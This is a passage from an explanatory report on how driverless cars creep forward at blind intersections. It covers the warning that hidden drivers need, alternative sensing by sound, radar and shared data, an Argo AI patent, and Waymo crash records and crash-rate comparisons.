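The resemblance is encouraging, but the data come from one driver at two junctions. Narksri chose the 6 metres by hand and warns that the best value may differ elsewhere.

### Drivers who don't react, and drivers who shouldn't have to

The weak assumption is that a driver who has seen the driverless car will give way to it. Drivers on a main road routinely pass cars waiting at side streets without slowing, and a car stopped with its nose at the edge of the road looks like it is giving way.

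Some drivers won't see the creeping car at all. McGill told MIT News that a distracted driver may take much longer to react. A driver who looks at a phone for five seconds travels 42 metres at 30 km/h and 69 metres at 50 km/h.

Cyclists are a harder case because many ride close to the kerb. When the driverless car's nose is at the edge of a 5 metre road, its sensor covers only 3.4 metres of the path of a cyclist riding 75 centimetres from the wall. At 20 km/h, the cyclist rides that distance in 0.6 seconds. The handlebars pass less than half a metre from the wall, so even a short creep puts the car's nose in the cyclist's way. Narksri and colleagues suggest that sounding the horn could make a hidden cyclist slow down, but they haven't modelled it.

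One can also object in principle that the cross traffic has priority, and the ego car's passengers save time by making other people brake. According to the National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025), an acceptable gap lets a side-street driver finish the manoeuvre "without unduly interfering" with traffic on the major road. A planner that relies on hidden drivers to yield accepts gaps that don't meet this standard.

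The usual reply is that a slow, short advance requires very little of other drivers. *Types of Problems*, from the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE), explains that street designers already try to give drivers enough sight distance to stop at every point along a street. Drivers should therefore be able to stop for the creeping car or steer round it if its nose comes out far enough ahead of them, which depends on how fast it creeps.

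### How slowly the car has to creep

Suppose a hidden driver first sees the nose as it passes the edge of the cross street. The driver reacts after t seconds and then brakes at a rate d from a speed v. The stopping distance is vt + v²/(2d), and dividing it by v gives the warning the driver needs, in seconds:

t + v/(2d)

Drivers with less warning than this are already so close that they reach the ego car before its nose gets into their path, as long as the nose takes at least that many seconds to get there. The ego car's sensor will have detected them by then, so the car can stop and let them finish passing. If the clear space between the corner and the side of a passing car is g metres, the ego car can therefore creep at no more than

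g / (t + v/(2d))

On the 5 metre roads, with traffic in the middle, g is 1.65 metres. Each cell in the table gives the hidden driver's stopping distance and the fastest creep speed that still leaves enough warning.

| Hidden driver | 30 km/h | 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts in 1 s, brakes hard (7 m/s²) | 13 m, 1.0 m/s | 28 m, 0.8 m/s |
| Reacts in 2.3 s, brakes hard | 24 m, 0.6 m/s | 46 m, 0.5 m/s |
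| Reacts in 2.3 s, brakes gently (1.5 m/s²) | 42 m, 0.3 m/s | 96 m, 0.2 m/s |

If a car creeps out at one metre per second, an alert driver approaching at 30 km/h can either get past first or stop in time. At 50 km/h, that creep is slightly too fast, because a driver who is between 23 and 28 metres away when the car's nose appears can do neither, although a small swerve would probably be enough to avoid a collision.

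Attention matters more than speed in how much warning a hidden driver needs. A driver who brakes hard needs 0.4 seconds more warning at 50 km/h than at 30 km/h, but 1.3 seconds more if they react in 2.3 seconds instead of one. A motorcyclist doing 60 km/h on a 30 km/h street would need about 0.6 seconds more warning than one riding at the limit, if both are alert and brake equally hard.

Creeping at 0.3 metres per second instead of 1 adds about 3.5 seconds on this road. If a collision counts as one million seconds of delay, as assumed earlier for real streets, the slower creep is worth it when it prevents more than about one collision per 290,000 crossings.

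No creeping speed gives enough warning to a driver who never looks up. But for most of the advance, the ego car doesn't need that driver to react. At one metre per second it can stop within 20 centimetres, or about 40 if its software takes 0.2 seconds to respond. Until its nose is about 1.25 metres past the edge, it can therefore stop short of any car it detects in time. At that point it can see 10 or 11 metres along the street, but it must creep about another half metre to see enough to cross. During that last stretch, its safety depends on somebody else reacting.

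If a passing car keeps to the near half of the road, g falls to 0.4 metres. The ego car would have to creep at 0.25 metres per second to warn an alert driver at 30 km/h, and below 0.1 metres per second to let a slow-reacting one brake gently. It could instead pause with its nose just past the edge, which gives the same warning but looks more like waiting than asking to go.

At the American stop sign, the parked cars on the left begin 10 metres from the ego car's path, so drivers in the near lane can see its nose while it is still behind the line of parked cars. An alert driver at 30 mph can stop in time if the ego car creeps no faster than 1.4 metres per second. For a driver who takes 2.3 seconds to react, the limit is about 0.6 metres per second if they brake hard and 0.24 if they brake gently.

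### What drivers do on real roads

There is little field evidence on how drivers respond to a car nosing out of a blind side street, and most of what exists concerns vehicles that everyone can see. In some of these studies, main-road drivers do make room. *Limited priority merge at unsignalized intersections*, an older study of congested junctions, reports that gaps between priority vehicles grew when other vehicles merged, particularly in heavy traffic. In India, drivers from side streets commonly force their way in, and *Defining and Analyzing Forceful Gap Behavior at Unsignalized Intersections* (Gupta, Chandra and Velmurugan, 2020) defines a forced entry by how it changes the speed of main-road vehicles.

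Both findings come from crowded roads, where traffic with priority is often slow and drivers expect others to push in. They are weak evidence of how a lone driver at 50 km/h would react on a quiet street, where a blind corner is most dangerous.

Recent evidence from Germany is closer to this case. Lee and Domeyer's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions* summarises a study by Zhang and Theisen, who used recordings of ordinary traffic at junctions where the road user coming from the right has priority. People were more likely to give up their priority when they arrived later, when they were turning right, and when the other road user was close to the centre of the road. Cyclists were more likely than drivers to disregard the priority rule. The finding about position fits the idea that others are more likely to make room for a car that is further out. However, neither road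 is the main one at these junctions, so drivers may be more willing to yield there than on a priority street.

According to the same editorial, professional drivers in Sweden were less likely than other drivers to yield to cyclists at a junction without traffic lights. A planner that assumes all drivers react the same way would therefore overestimate how often delivery vans and taxis yield.

Drivers may also miss a signal that is too small. In a driving simulator, Mohammad and colleagues had an oncoming vehicle slow briefly to signal its intention to drivers who were deciding whether to overtake. Lee and Domeyer report that this changed neither the gaps drivers accepted nor their response times, perhaps because the braking was too slight to perceive in the simulator. Drivers also behaved the same way whether or not they thought the other vehicle was automated, which suggests that they will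 respond to a creeping driverless car about as they would to one with a human driver.

In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Barry Brown, who films self-driving cars in the United States, describes how they stop at four-way intersections and take a long time to decide. Sometimes one sets off at the same moment as another car and then stops again, leaving the other driver unsure whether it is going. Hannah Pelikan, who works with Brown, argues that when people make space for a driverless car, it should accelerate quickly and take the opportunity.

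At a blind corner, the driverless car can follow that advice only once it can see the driver who has slowed down and it has checked that nobody is coming the other way. Until then, a steady creep is probably easier for other people to understand than repeated short advances and stops.

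## Can a car find out what is hidden without moving?

A driverless car waiting at the stop line may be able to learn some of what it would find out by creeping forward. It could watch the reactions of drivers who can see round the corner, or receive data from other vehicles and roadside sensors. It could also detect what is hidden using sound, which bends round obstacles, or radar, whose waves bounce off walls.

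A source of information has to be very reliable to replace the creep. At the American stop sign, with 360 vehicles an hour, the chance of a hidden conflict is 39%, and each conflict counts as 10,000 seconds of delay if one in 100 ends in a collision. Creeping adds about 3.5 seconds of delay if the street is empty. Under the break-even rule, the car should skip the creep only if the remaining chance of a conflict is below 0.035%. A source that never gives a false alarm would have to miss fewer than one hidden vehicle in 1,800 to get the chance that low.

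The requirement is looser if conflicts rarely end in collisions. If one conflict in 2,000 ends in a collision, the source could miss one vehicle in 90. The requirement is also looser where creeping is dangerous. If putting the nose into the lane adds a one in 50,000 chance of a collision, the source could miss about one vehicle in 270.

### Reading the drivers in view

If a driver on the main road stops for no visible reason, something may be coming that only that driver can see. Itkina, Mun and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a three-step calculation in *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors*.

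1. For each visible driver, the software takes one second of positions, headings, speeds and accelerations.
2. A neural network converts that second of driving into several possible maps of the area in front of the driver, each with a probability. The maps cover 20 by 30 metres in one-metre cells.
3. The software combines the maps from all visible drivers and uses them to fill in only the cells that the ego car can't see.

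The method was trained and tested on recordings of a real unsignalised intersection. In one example, a car waiting to turn left blocks the driverless car's view of oncoming traffic. The software marks the hidden lane as occupied while that car waits and as free when it starts to turn.

Across the test set, the method classified 72.2% of hidden cells correctly, compared with 68.2% for an older method that first sorts driving into clusters. But it recognised only 66.0% of the occupied cells, compared with 83.4% for the older method, and missing an occupied cell is the more dangerous error for a car deciding whether to cross. If those rates applied to whole vehicles at the stop sign, a "free" result would lower the chance of a hidden conflict from 39% to about 23% with the new method and 13% with the older one, and creeping would still be well worth the delay.

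A driver who starts to turn has judged the gap for their own manoeuvre, but the driverless car would set off a second or two later and might need longer to clear the road.

Lange, Li and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Scene Informer*, let the planner query chosen points in a hidden area instead of filling in a whole map. For each point, their network estimates the probability that a road user is there and predicts up to seven paths it might take. The network also uses the lane layout, which the earlier method ignored. They simulated blocked views in Waymo's recorded traffic and report better results than the earlier methods. At the stop sign, a planner could place the points on the dangerous stretch between 23 and 52 metres away.

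Such inferences can also lead a car to go. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) includes two constructed examples at a junction where a building blocks the view. In one, a car on the main road slows to a rolling stop, and the driverless car infers that traffic is coming from the hidden side and gives way. In the other, a car on the main road stays stopped for longer. The driverless car infers that a hidden vehicle is blocking the stopped car, and turns left through the space the stopped car has left. The second inference is much riskier, because the other driver might instead have stopped for a pedestrian or to read a message.

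Other drivers' behavior often provides no useful information. A driver at constant speed could be on an open road or in moving traffic, and the network of Itkina and colleagues gave the two possibilities almost equal probability for one such driver. On a quiet street, there may be no other driver in view. In either case, the planner has to keep its original estimate of the risk and creep forward.

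### Asking another vehicle

Vehicles can also share sensor data by radio. *Situation-aware Autonomous Driving Decision Making with Cooperative Perception on Demand* (Liu, 2024) describes a POMDP planner that treats a request for data as an action. Twice a second, it chooses whether to request data from the vehicle that most affects its plans, and whether the car should speed up, slow down or hold its speed. Each request carries a small penalty because radio capacity is limited, but the planner earns a reward for requesting data when the other vehicle behaves unusually or a collision with it is close.

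In the main test, the simulated ego car followed another car towards a T-junction where a third vehicle was out of sight. When the leading car braked for the hidden vehicle, the ego car requested the leading car's view and slowed down early. Over 100 trials, the ego car braked earlier and kept a larger gap than it did with a planner that never used shared data, and it did almost as well as with one that always used it.

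Liu measured distances between vehicles, not time saved, and assumed that messages arrive instantly. The test was also about following another car safely. The first car at a stop sign has no car ahead with a better view to send it data, so it would need to get that from cross traffic or a roadside sensor.

### Deciding which messages to trust

Zhang (2024), in *Efficient and Anticipatory Behavior Planning under Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, a Munich doctoral thesis, adds shared data to a POMDP planner with phantom road users. The planner doesn't add the reported vehicles to its own list. It uses each message only to raise or lower the probability that a phantom exists:

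new probability = old probability ± (1 − age of the message in seconds) × trust

The sign is positive if the sender detects a vehicle near the phantom's position and negative if it detects none. Trust is 1.0 for a government-certified roadside device, 0.9 for a car of the same or an associated brand, 0.8 for an uncertified device such as a webcam, and 0.7 for a car of another brand. The planner ignores messages that are at least one second old. If senders disagree, it uses a message that reports a vehicle.

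A report that a stretch of road is empty also expires, because a new vehicle can drive in from outside the sender's view. The planner treats the report as valid for as long as a vehicle would need to get from the edge of that view to the phantom's position. At a simulated crosswalk, the car still slowed down when the roadside sensor's view ended close to the crossing, but drove straight through when another sensor covered more of the surroundings.

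Zhang ran each planner 500 times on a left turn past a large building, with another vehicle sending data about the hidden lane.

| Hidden lane | Planner | Average speed | Collisions | Runs out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Own sensors only | 5.25 m/s | 0% | 3% |
| Empty | With messages | 6.48 m/s | 0% | 0% |
| One vehicle | Own sensors only | 5.05 m/s | 1.2% | 2% |
| One vehicle | With messages | 5.73 m/s | 0% | 0% |

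Over a 100-metre route, those speeds would save about 3.6 seconds when the lane is empty and a little over two seconds when it isn't. The saving with an empty lane is close to the time that creeping adds at the American stop sign.

In another test, the messages arrived one second late. A planner that added the reported vehicles directly to its own list turned in front of the hidden car and collided with it. Zhang's planner ignored the late message, slowed down until it could see enough and then drove on.

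However, the formula can lower the probability of a hidden vehicle too much. Suppose a car of another brand sends a message 0.3 seconds old that reports an empty lane. The message lowers the probability by 49 percentage points, so a 39% chance becomes zero. If a trust of 0.7 meant that the sender detects seven out of ten hidden vehicles, Bayes' rule would lower the chance only to about 16%. Designers who use the formula for real crossings would need to set a minimum probability above zero.

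Traffic mirrors are a simpler way to share a view. In simulation, a mirror opposite a blind junction let Zhang's planner keep the car at a fairly high speed where it would otherwise have crept. When a truck ahead hid the mirror, one version of the planner made the car drop back to see it for longer. The simulator supplied the mirror readings, so the test doesn't show how well a camera could read a small, curved or dirty mirror.

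### What a missing message means

If no usable message arrives, Zhang's planner keeps the phantom's original probability and creeps as it would without a radio. When a message does arrive, the receiver can distinguish an empty stretch from an unchecked one, because the European standard format for these messages includes the area that the sender can observe.

Suppose instead that vehicles broadcast only their own positions and that every broadcast gets through. If the driverless car receives none, any hidden vehicle must be one that doesn't broadcast. The table gives the chance of a hidden conflict in this case at 360 vehicles an hour.

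| Share of vehicles that broadcast | Chance of a hidden conflict when none is heard |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.05% |

Even the last figure is slightly above the 0.035% at which the car could skip the creep, and cyclists would probably be among the last road users to broadcast. Roadside sensors avoid this problem because they detect vehicles with or without radios. Müller and colleagues used them in their test near Ulm, but a city would have to install and maintain them at every corner where cars would rely on them.

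### Hearing a car behind the corner

A car can listen for hidden traffic without help from other vehicles. Schulz, Mattar and colleagues (2020), in *Hearing What You Cannot See*, put 56 microphones on the roof of a Toyota Prius and recorded at five blind T-junctions in Delft. The loudest sound from a hidden car usually comes from the wrong side, because it bounces off the opposite wall. A method that relied on the loudest direction was right only 64% of the time, even though it did not have to recognise when the road was empty.

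They therefore trained a classifier on the whole pattern of sound from different directions over one second. It chose between a hidden car on the left, a hidden car on the right, a car in view and no car. The classifier was right 92% of the time when the Prius was standing 7 to 10 metres from the junction.

In a separate test, the classifier was right 94% of the time just before the other car came into view. A camera-based detector took more than a second longer to reach the same accuracy. Much of that delay arose because the camera needs to see a good part of the car first. Earlier in the recordings, the classifier's average output still favoured "no car".

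Even one extra second of warning would change little at the stop line. It would give the ego car 2.1 seconds instead of 1.1 and lower the chance of a hidden conflict from 39% to 32%.

Accuracy fell to 76% when the Prius was driving at about 15 km/h, and to between 53% and 56% when the classifier was also trained on one type of street and tested on the other. With the Prius moving, the classifier labelled many hidden cars on the left as "no car", so that label is weak evidence of an empty road. Schulz and colleagues also kept other motor traffic away from the test junctions, and most of the recordings used the same Škoda. The microphones are cheap, though, at about a dollar each, and the best set of seven did about as well as all 56.

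A planner needs an arrival time as well as a direction. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) estimates how fast an unseen vehicle is approaching from how quickly its sound grows. Sound energy falls with the square of distance, so for a vehicle approaching at a steady speed,

time to arrival = 2 / (fractional growth of sound energy per second)

If the sound energy is growing at a rate of 67% a second, the vehicle is about three seconds away, whatever its speed. This estimate assumes that the sound comes straight from the vehicle, so echoes in a narrow street could make it wrong.

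Much of the work is still about basic measurement. *Spatio-Temporal Calibration of a Vehicle-Mounted Microphone Array for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a car's cameras and lidar to locate its microphones to within centimetres, because errors there distort the estimated direction of a sound. It also claims that a car can hear traffic at a blind intersection "long before the source comes into view", which is more optimistic than the Delft results. *AcousticBEV* (2026) provides recordings from 32 roof microphones in varied traffic, matched with the positions of nearby vehicles. It notes that an earlier system for locating vehicles around corners had been tested only from a stationary car, with a single vehicle to locate.

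### Radar reflected off walls

At radar wavelengths of a few millimetres, a plastered wall or the side of a parked car acts as a mirror. A radar can therefore detect a hidden road user by bouncing a signal off the wall, which returns by the same path. The echo seems to come from behind the wall, so the car's software locates the wall with lidar and reflects the echo's apparent position across it to find where the road user is. The Doppler shift, a change in frequency caused by movement, gives the road user's speed.

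Scheiner, Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Around Street Corners*, tested a radar in a car's front bumper outdoors, using 100 recordings of hidden pedestrians and cyclists. The radar detected them through reflections off surfaces such as house walls, a guard rail and parked cars. The average position error was about 12 centimetres. Tracking accuracy, a score that falls with every miss, false alarm and confused identity, was 0.58 for hidden road users and 0.85 for visible ones. They didn't test hidden cars, but they expect radar to detect them much more easily. They also didn't measure how many seconds of warning the radar would give.

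At the American stop sign, suppose cars are also parked along the far kerb, with their sides half a metre from the lanes. From the stop line, a bumper radar sees 19 metres of the near lane to the left directly. If the far row were a perfect mirror, the radar would see 65 metres by reflection. A car at 30 mph covers 65 metres in 4.9 seconds, and the ego car needs 3.9 seconds to cross, so it could in principle go without creeping. But the reflecting surface would have to run from about 12 to 42 metres down the street, and real parked cars have curved sides and gaps between them. Where the far side is open ground, there is no surface to reflect the signal, so the radar detects nothing beyond its direct view, whether or not a car is coming.

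The latest results come from much easier conditions. In *Doppler-aided Position-Velocity Tracking of Hidden Objects using mmWave Radar*, Cheon, Garg and Dave (2026) tracked a small robot indoors with an average error of 9 centimetres. The radar was stationary, and the robot moved at up to 1 metre per second in an area about 1.5 metres square. Position errors nearly doubled as the robot's speed rose from 0.25 to 1 metre per second. A car at 30 mph travels at about 13 times the robot's top speed.

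### Using an unreliable warning

An information source that is too weak to replace creeping can still make it safer. If a conflict is treated as equivalent to 10,000 seconds of delay, a warning with only a 1% chance of being right justifies waiting up to 100 seconds. The car can therefore wait when any source gives a warning, but it should not skip the creep just because a source gives no warning. The wait needs a time limit, because false alarms from a nearby building site could otherwise hold the car there all day.

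An extra second of warning helps more at the edge of the lane than at the stop line. With its nose at the edge, the ego car can see 25 metres to the left, which an approaching car covers in 1.9 seconds, but it needs 3.5 seconds to get clear from a standstill. If it could reliably hear cars from the left 1.6 seconds before they came into view, it wouldn't have to put its nose into the near lane to check for them. The Delft microphones don't give that much warning and are far too inaccurate to rely on.

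## What have driverless cars done at blind intersections on public roads?

Companies that run driverless cars publish little about how those cars handle a blind corner. One detailed description is a patent that the US patent office granted to Argo AI, a Pittsburgh company that closed later the same year. In *Method of handling occlusions at intersections in operation of autonomous vehicle* (Petroff, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2022), the car goes through these steps:

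1. The software uses a map or the cameras to find the conflict zone. It sets a stop line before the intersection and a conflict line where the car's lane begins to overlap the cross traffic's lane.
2. If there is a stop sign, the car stops at the stop line.
3. The car moves on towards the conflict line, no faster than a set threshold speed. This is the creep.
4. The software calculates a target distance along the cross street and checks whether anything hides part of the street within it.
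5. If something does, the software places a phantom vehicle there, heading for the intersection at the speed limit, for example. It compares the phantom's arrival time with the time the car needs to clear the conflict zone.
6. If the car would clear the zone first, it keeps going. Otherwise it slows down and looks again, or speeds up if it could get through first without breaking the speed limit.
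7. If the car reaches the conflict line and still can't be sure of clearing the zone, it stops and waits for an override.

The software tests points along the cross street's lane by laying a vehicle-sized shape over each one. It places a phantom only where the whole shape is hidden, since a real vehicle at any other point would be partly in view.

The patent gives a simple formula for the target distance:

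D_target = D_vehicle × S_object / S_vehicle

D_vehicle is the car's distance from the conflict zone, S_vehicle is its current speed, and S_object is the assumed speed of cross traffic. At the American stop sign, a car creeping at 1 metre per second with its nose 3 metres from the lane has a target distance of 40 metres, but it can see only 15 metres. The target shrinks as the car moves forward. When the nose is 1.3 metres from the lane, the target is about 17 metres and the car can see 18 metres, so it passes the test.

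The ego car shouldn't go, though, because a vehicle just out of view would arrive in 1.3 seconds and the ego car needs about 3.2 seconds to get clear. The formula measures only the distance to the near edge of the conflict zone, so it tests whether the ego car would get there first. Petroff and colleagues define the target distance by when the car gets through and allow for other equations, so Argo AI's engineers may well have used a stricter one.

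With a stricter formula, the car would stop at the conflict line and get stuck there, the same deadlock that worst-case planning causes. A human operator, a timer or another check for obstacles can override the stop. A timer makes sense when a bus that will soon leave is blocking the view, but when parked cars are blocking it, a longer wait doesn't make crossing any safer. An operator who relies on the car's own cameras can't see round the corner either.

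A patent is evidence of a design, not of its use. It doesn't establish that Argo AI's test cars ever drove this way.

### Three crashes behind larger vehicles

Nyberg and colleagues describe three collisions between driverless Waymo cars and road users hidden by another vehicle. Waymo had to report each one to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, under a rule called the Standing General Order (SGO).

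The first report, Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2023), describes a crash in San Francisco in September 2023. The Waymo car stopped at a stop sign while a city bus crossed the intersection towards it. The car set off as the bus was leaving and collided with a passenger car that the bus had hidden. Nyberg and colleagues date the crash to October, but that is when Waymo filed the report.

The second crash involved a cyclist at 17th Street and Mississippi Street in San Francisco on February 6, 2024, according to a Waymo statement quoted by Wessling (2024) in *Driverless Waymo AV collides with bicyclist in SF accident*. According to Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024), the car took its turn at a four-way stop while a delivery truck was still crossing. A cyclist following the truck then turned sharply left in front of the car, which braked hard but couldn't stop in time.

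The third happened in Phoenix in a different situation, according to Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024). The Waymo car was driving straight on, past an SUV stopped in the next lane behind queuing traffic. An oncoming car turned left through the gap in front of the SUV and across the Waymo car's path.

| Hidden by | Signs or signals in the report | Waymo car's speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
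| City bus, September 2023 | Stop sign | 8 mph | Damage to both cars, no reported injuries |
| Delivery truck, February 2024 | Four-way stop | 11 mph | Minor injuries to the cyclist |
| SUV, March 2024 | None mentioned | 25 mph | Minor injury to a passenger in the other car |

None of the reports mentions a traffic light. At the two stop signs, the Waymo cars were moving at 3.6 and 4.9 metres per second, several times the 1 metre per second of a careful creep, so they were crossing rather than creeping. In both cases, the vehicle blocking the view was driving away, so the car could probably have got a clear view by waiting another second or two at the line. In Phoenix, the car had no reason to stop, and only passing the SUV more slowly would have helped. At 25 mph, the car needs about 10 metres to stop even if it brakes very hard.

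Nyberg and colleagues write that the reports "assign no blame", but Waymo did state that the cyclist had entered the intersection without stopping or yielding. This is one party's account. If it is right, a planner that guards only against hidden road users who obey traffic law would not have had to allow for this cyclist.

### Crashes while edging forward or waiting

In other crashes Waymo reported, its cars were moving slowly or stopped near a corner. In January 2024, a car at a San Francisco stop sign moved slowly forward and to the right as a bus turned left into a narrow road, and the two collided (Waymo, *NHTSA SGO crash report*, 2024). That August in Phoenix, a car waiting to turn left pulled slowly into the intersection and stopped for fast oncoming traffic. It and a passenger car then collided (Waymo, *NHTSA SGO crash report*, 2024).

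A driverless car can also get hit without edging out. Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025) describes a San Francisco crash that May in which a car turning left from the cross street hit a Waymo car waiting at a stop sign on a narrow street with parked cars.

The reported speed of the Waymo car was zero in all three cases, and nobody reported an injury. These are the closest public records to a creeping crash, but Waymo doesn't say that either forward movement was meant to get a better view. Nobody outside the company knows how many times its cars edged forward without trouble, so these records can't be used to calculate a rate.

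### What Apple's 11 reports can show

California requires companies that test driverless cars to report disengagements, when the software or a safety driver ends automated driving. Nyberg and colleagues found 11 disengagements in Apple's 2023 reports where the sensors' field of view "was obstructed" and the safety driver had to take over.

It's unclear from the wording whether any of the 11 happened at an intersection, or what was in the way. Apple filed 3,194 disengagement reports that year, almost half of the state's 6,562 (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024, *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*). The 11 are about one in 290 of Apple's reports.

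Blocked views could be a common problem even if the reported number is low. California gives companies no standard categories, and each decides what counts. Waymo simulates what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over, and leaves out cases where nothing bad would have followed. Many drivers also take over out of caution. Khan and colleagues sorted the 2022 and 2023 reports into 38 causes. None of them is a blocked view, though they reproduce a list of human drivers' errors that includes "obstructed vision."

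Disengagement reports also leave out most of the relevant driving. The latest set, which California DMV (2026) announced in February, covers more than 9 million miles by cars with testing permits, but the Waymo cars in the three crashes were running on deployment permits.

California's collision form is more promising because it has a box for "vision obscurement", as seen in a January 2026 form on file with the California DMV. Researchers could count the reports with that box ticked, but they could not tell from the tick whether the car had crept forward, waited or gone straight out.

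### Crash rates at intersections

Waymo compares its crash record with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Up to June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 15 collisions with other vehicles at intersections in which someone reported an injury, compared with an estimated 404 for human drivers, a 96% reduction. For collisions that set off an airbag, the figures were 12 and 241. Waymo had earlier reported the same 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections over 56.7 million miles.

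The human figure comes from police reports in the same cities, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers adjust it for the areas where the cars drive most, and raise it because drivers don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the 404 would fall to about 275 and the reduction would still be about 95%.

Both sides of the comparison include crashes regardless of fault. If someone hits a Waymo car waiting at a stop sign and anyone reports an injury, the crash counts against Waymo.

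The intersection category is a poor match for blind corners, however, because it also includes open crossings and intersections with traffic lights. Collisions with cyclists are in a separate category, where Waymo had 9 when 65 were expected. Of the three crashes that Nyberg and colleagues describe, only the one in Phoenix seems to fit the intersection injury count. The crash with the cyclist belongs in the cyclist category, and nobody reported an injury in the bus crash.

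Routing could also make the result look better than it should. A robotaxi can go around the block to avoid a bad corner, and adjusting for areas of the city probably wouldn't account for that.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a smaller but still large advantage. The researchers read the crash descriptions that companies had filed with NHTSA up to December 2024 and picked out the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. The driverless cars were seldom the main contributor, though the researchers had to judge this from the companies' own descriptions. The mileage figures also came from Waymo, and the result covers all such crashes, not only those at intersections.

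For other companies, even a crash rate can't be calculated, because NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* doesn't require them to report how far their vehicles drive. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep the description of a crash confidential. Consumer Reports objected in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that researchers need those descriptions to understand how a crash happened. For a crash at a blind corner, the description is usually the only part of the report that would mention a hidden vehicle.

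In an NHTSA analysis, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) sorted 1,437 crashes of light vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025. In about 9% of them, or roughly 130 crashes, the vehicles' paths crossed or one vehicle turned across or into the other's path. Rear-end crashes made up 31%. In about 60% of crashes with the automated system engaged, the driverless vehicle was standing still.

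These figures put a loose upper limit on the danger of creeping. If a Waymo car meets a blind intersection once every ten miles, which is a guess, Waymo's cars would have made about 27 million such crossings by June 2026. Even if all 15 injury crashes had happened at those intersections, that would be one in 1.8 million crossings. This limit covers all crossings, whether the cars crept, waited or went straight across, and it leaves out crashes involving cyclists or pedestrians and crashes without injuries.

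### What regulators have investigated

Federal investigations have touched on intersections but have not focused on creeping. In 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 22 incidents with Waymo cars, 17 of them crashes. The incidents included collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, and cases where the car appeared to disobey traffic signs or signals.

In 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and down its other side. The investigation is about the duty to stay stopped, but the case also shows a danger of edging round an obstruction, since a school bus with its stop arm out is a strong sign that children may be crossing.

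The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the empty car had turned left at a stop sign and was driving up the next street, past five cars queued in the opposite direction, when the child got out of the fifth car and stepped into the road. The Waymo had already left the intersection, so creeping at the stop line would not have helped unless the car had also driven slowly past the queue.

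### Hesitation and blocked traffic

Cars that wait too long leave fewer records than cars that crash. Fortune (2023) reported that San Francisco officials wanted more operating data after several incidents, including one in which a Waymo car stopped in an intersection and held up traffic. In its 2024 inquiry, NHTSA sent Waymo a list of incidents that included videos and posts from the public. Among them were a line of cars blocking a road in San Francisco and unspecified behaviour at a stop sign near a bus in Phoenix. These reports can help an investigator decide what to look into, but they can't be used to calculate how often such incidents happen.

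California asks companies to report somewhat more. The DMV's *AV Incident Reporting Email Address* (2023) covers cars that get stuck and need staff to help, and cases where a car brings itself to a safe stop and someone calls a remote operator. A deadlock at a blind corner might qualify, but a car that hesitates for 40 seconds and then goes would not, even with six drivers waiting behind it.

Hesitation can also lead to a crash. In October 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco started moving on a green light, then stopped short of the intersection because there might not be room to clear it. While stopped, it was in a collision with a passenger car, according to Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025). Stopping was reasonable, since the car might otherwise have blocked the intersection.

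Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo cars 40% less often than they ran into the back of human-driven cars. The rate might have been higher than for human drivers if driverless cars often stopped where people behind them expected them to go. But the figure covers every kind of road except freeways and interstates, so Waymo's record could still be worse at blind corners, where a car may stop twice.

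None of these public sources measures the delay or the risk of creeping itself. That would take a record of each crossing that shows how far the car could see from the line, how far its nose went into the lane, how long it waited and whether anyone had to brake. Driverless cars probably record most of this already. An outsider could collect it more slowly with a video camera at a known corner.
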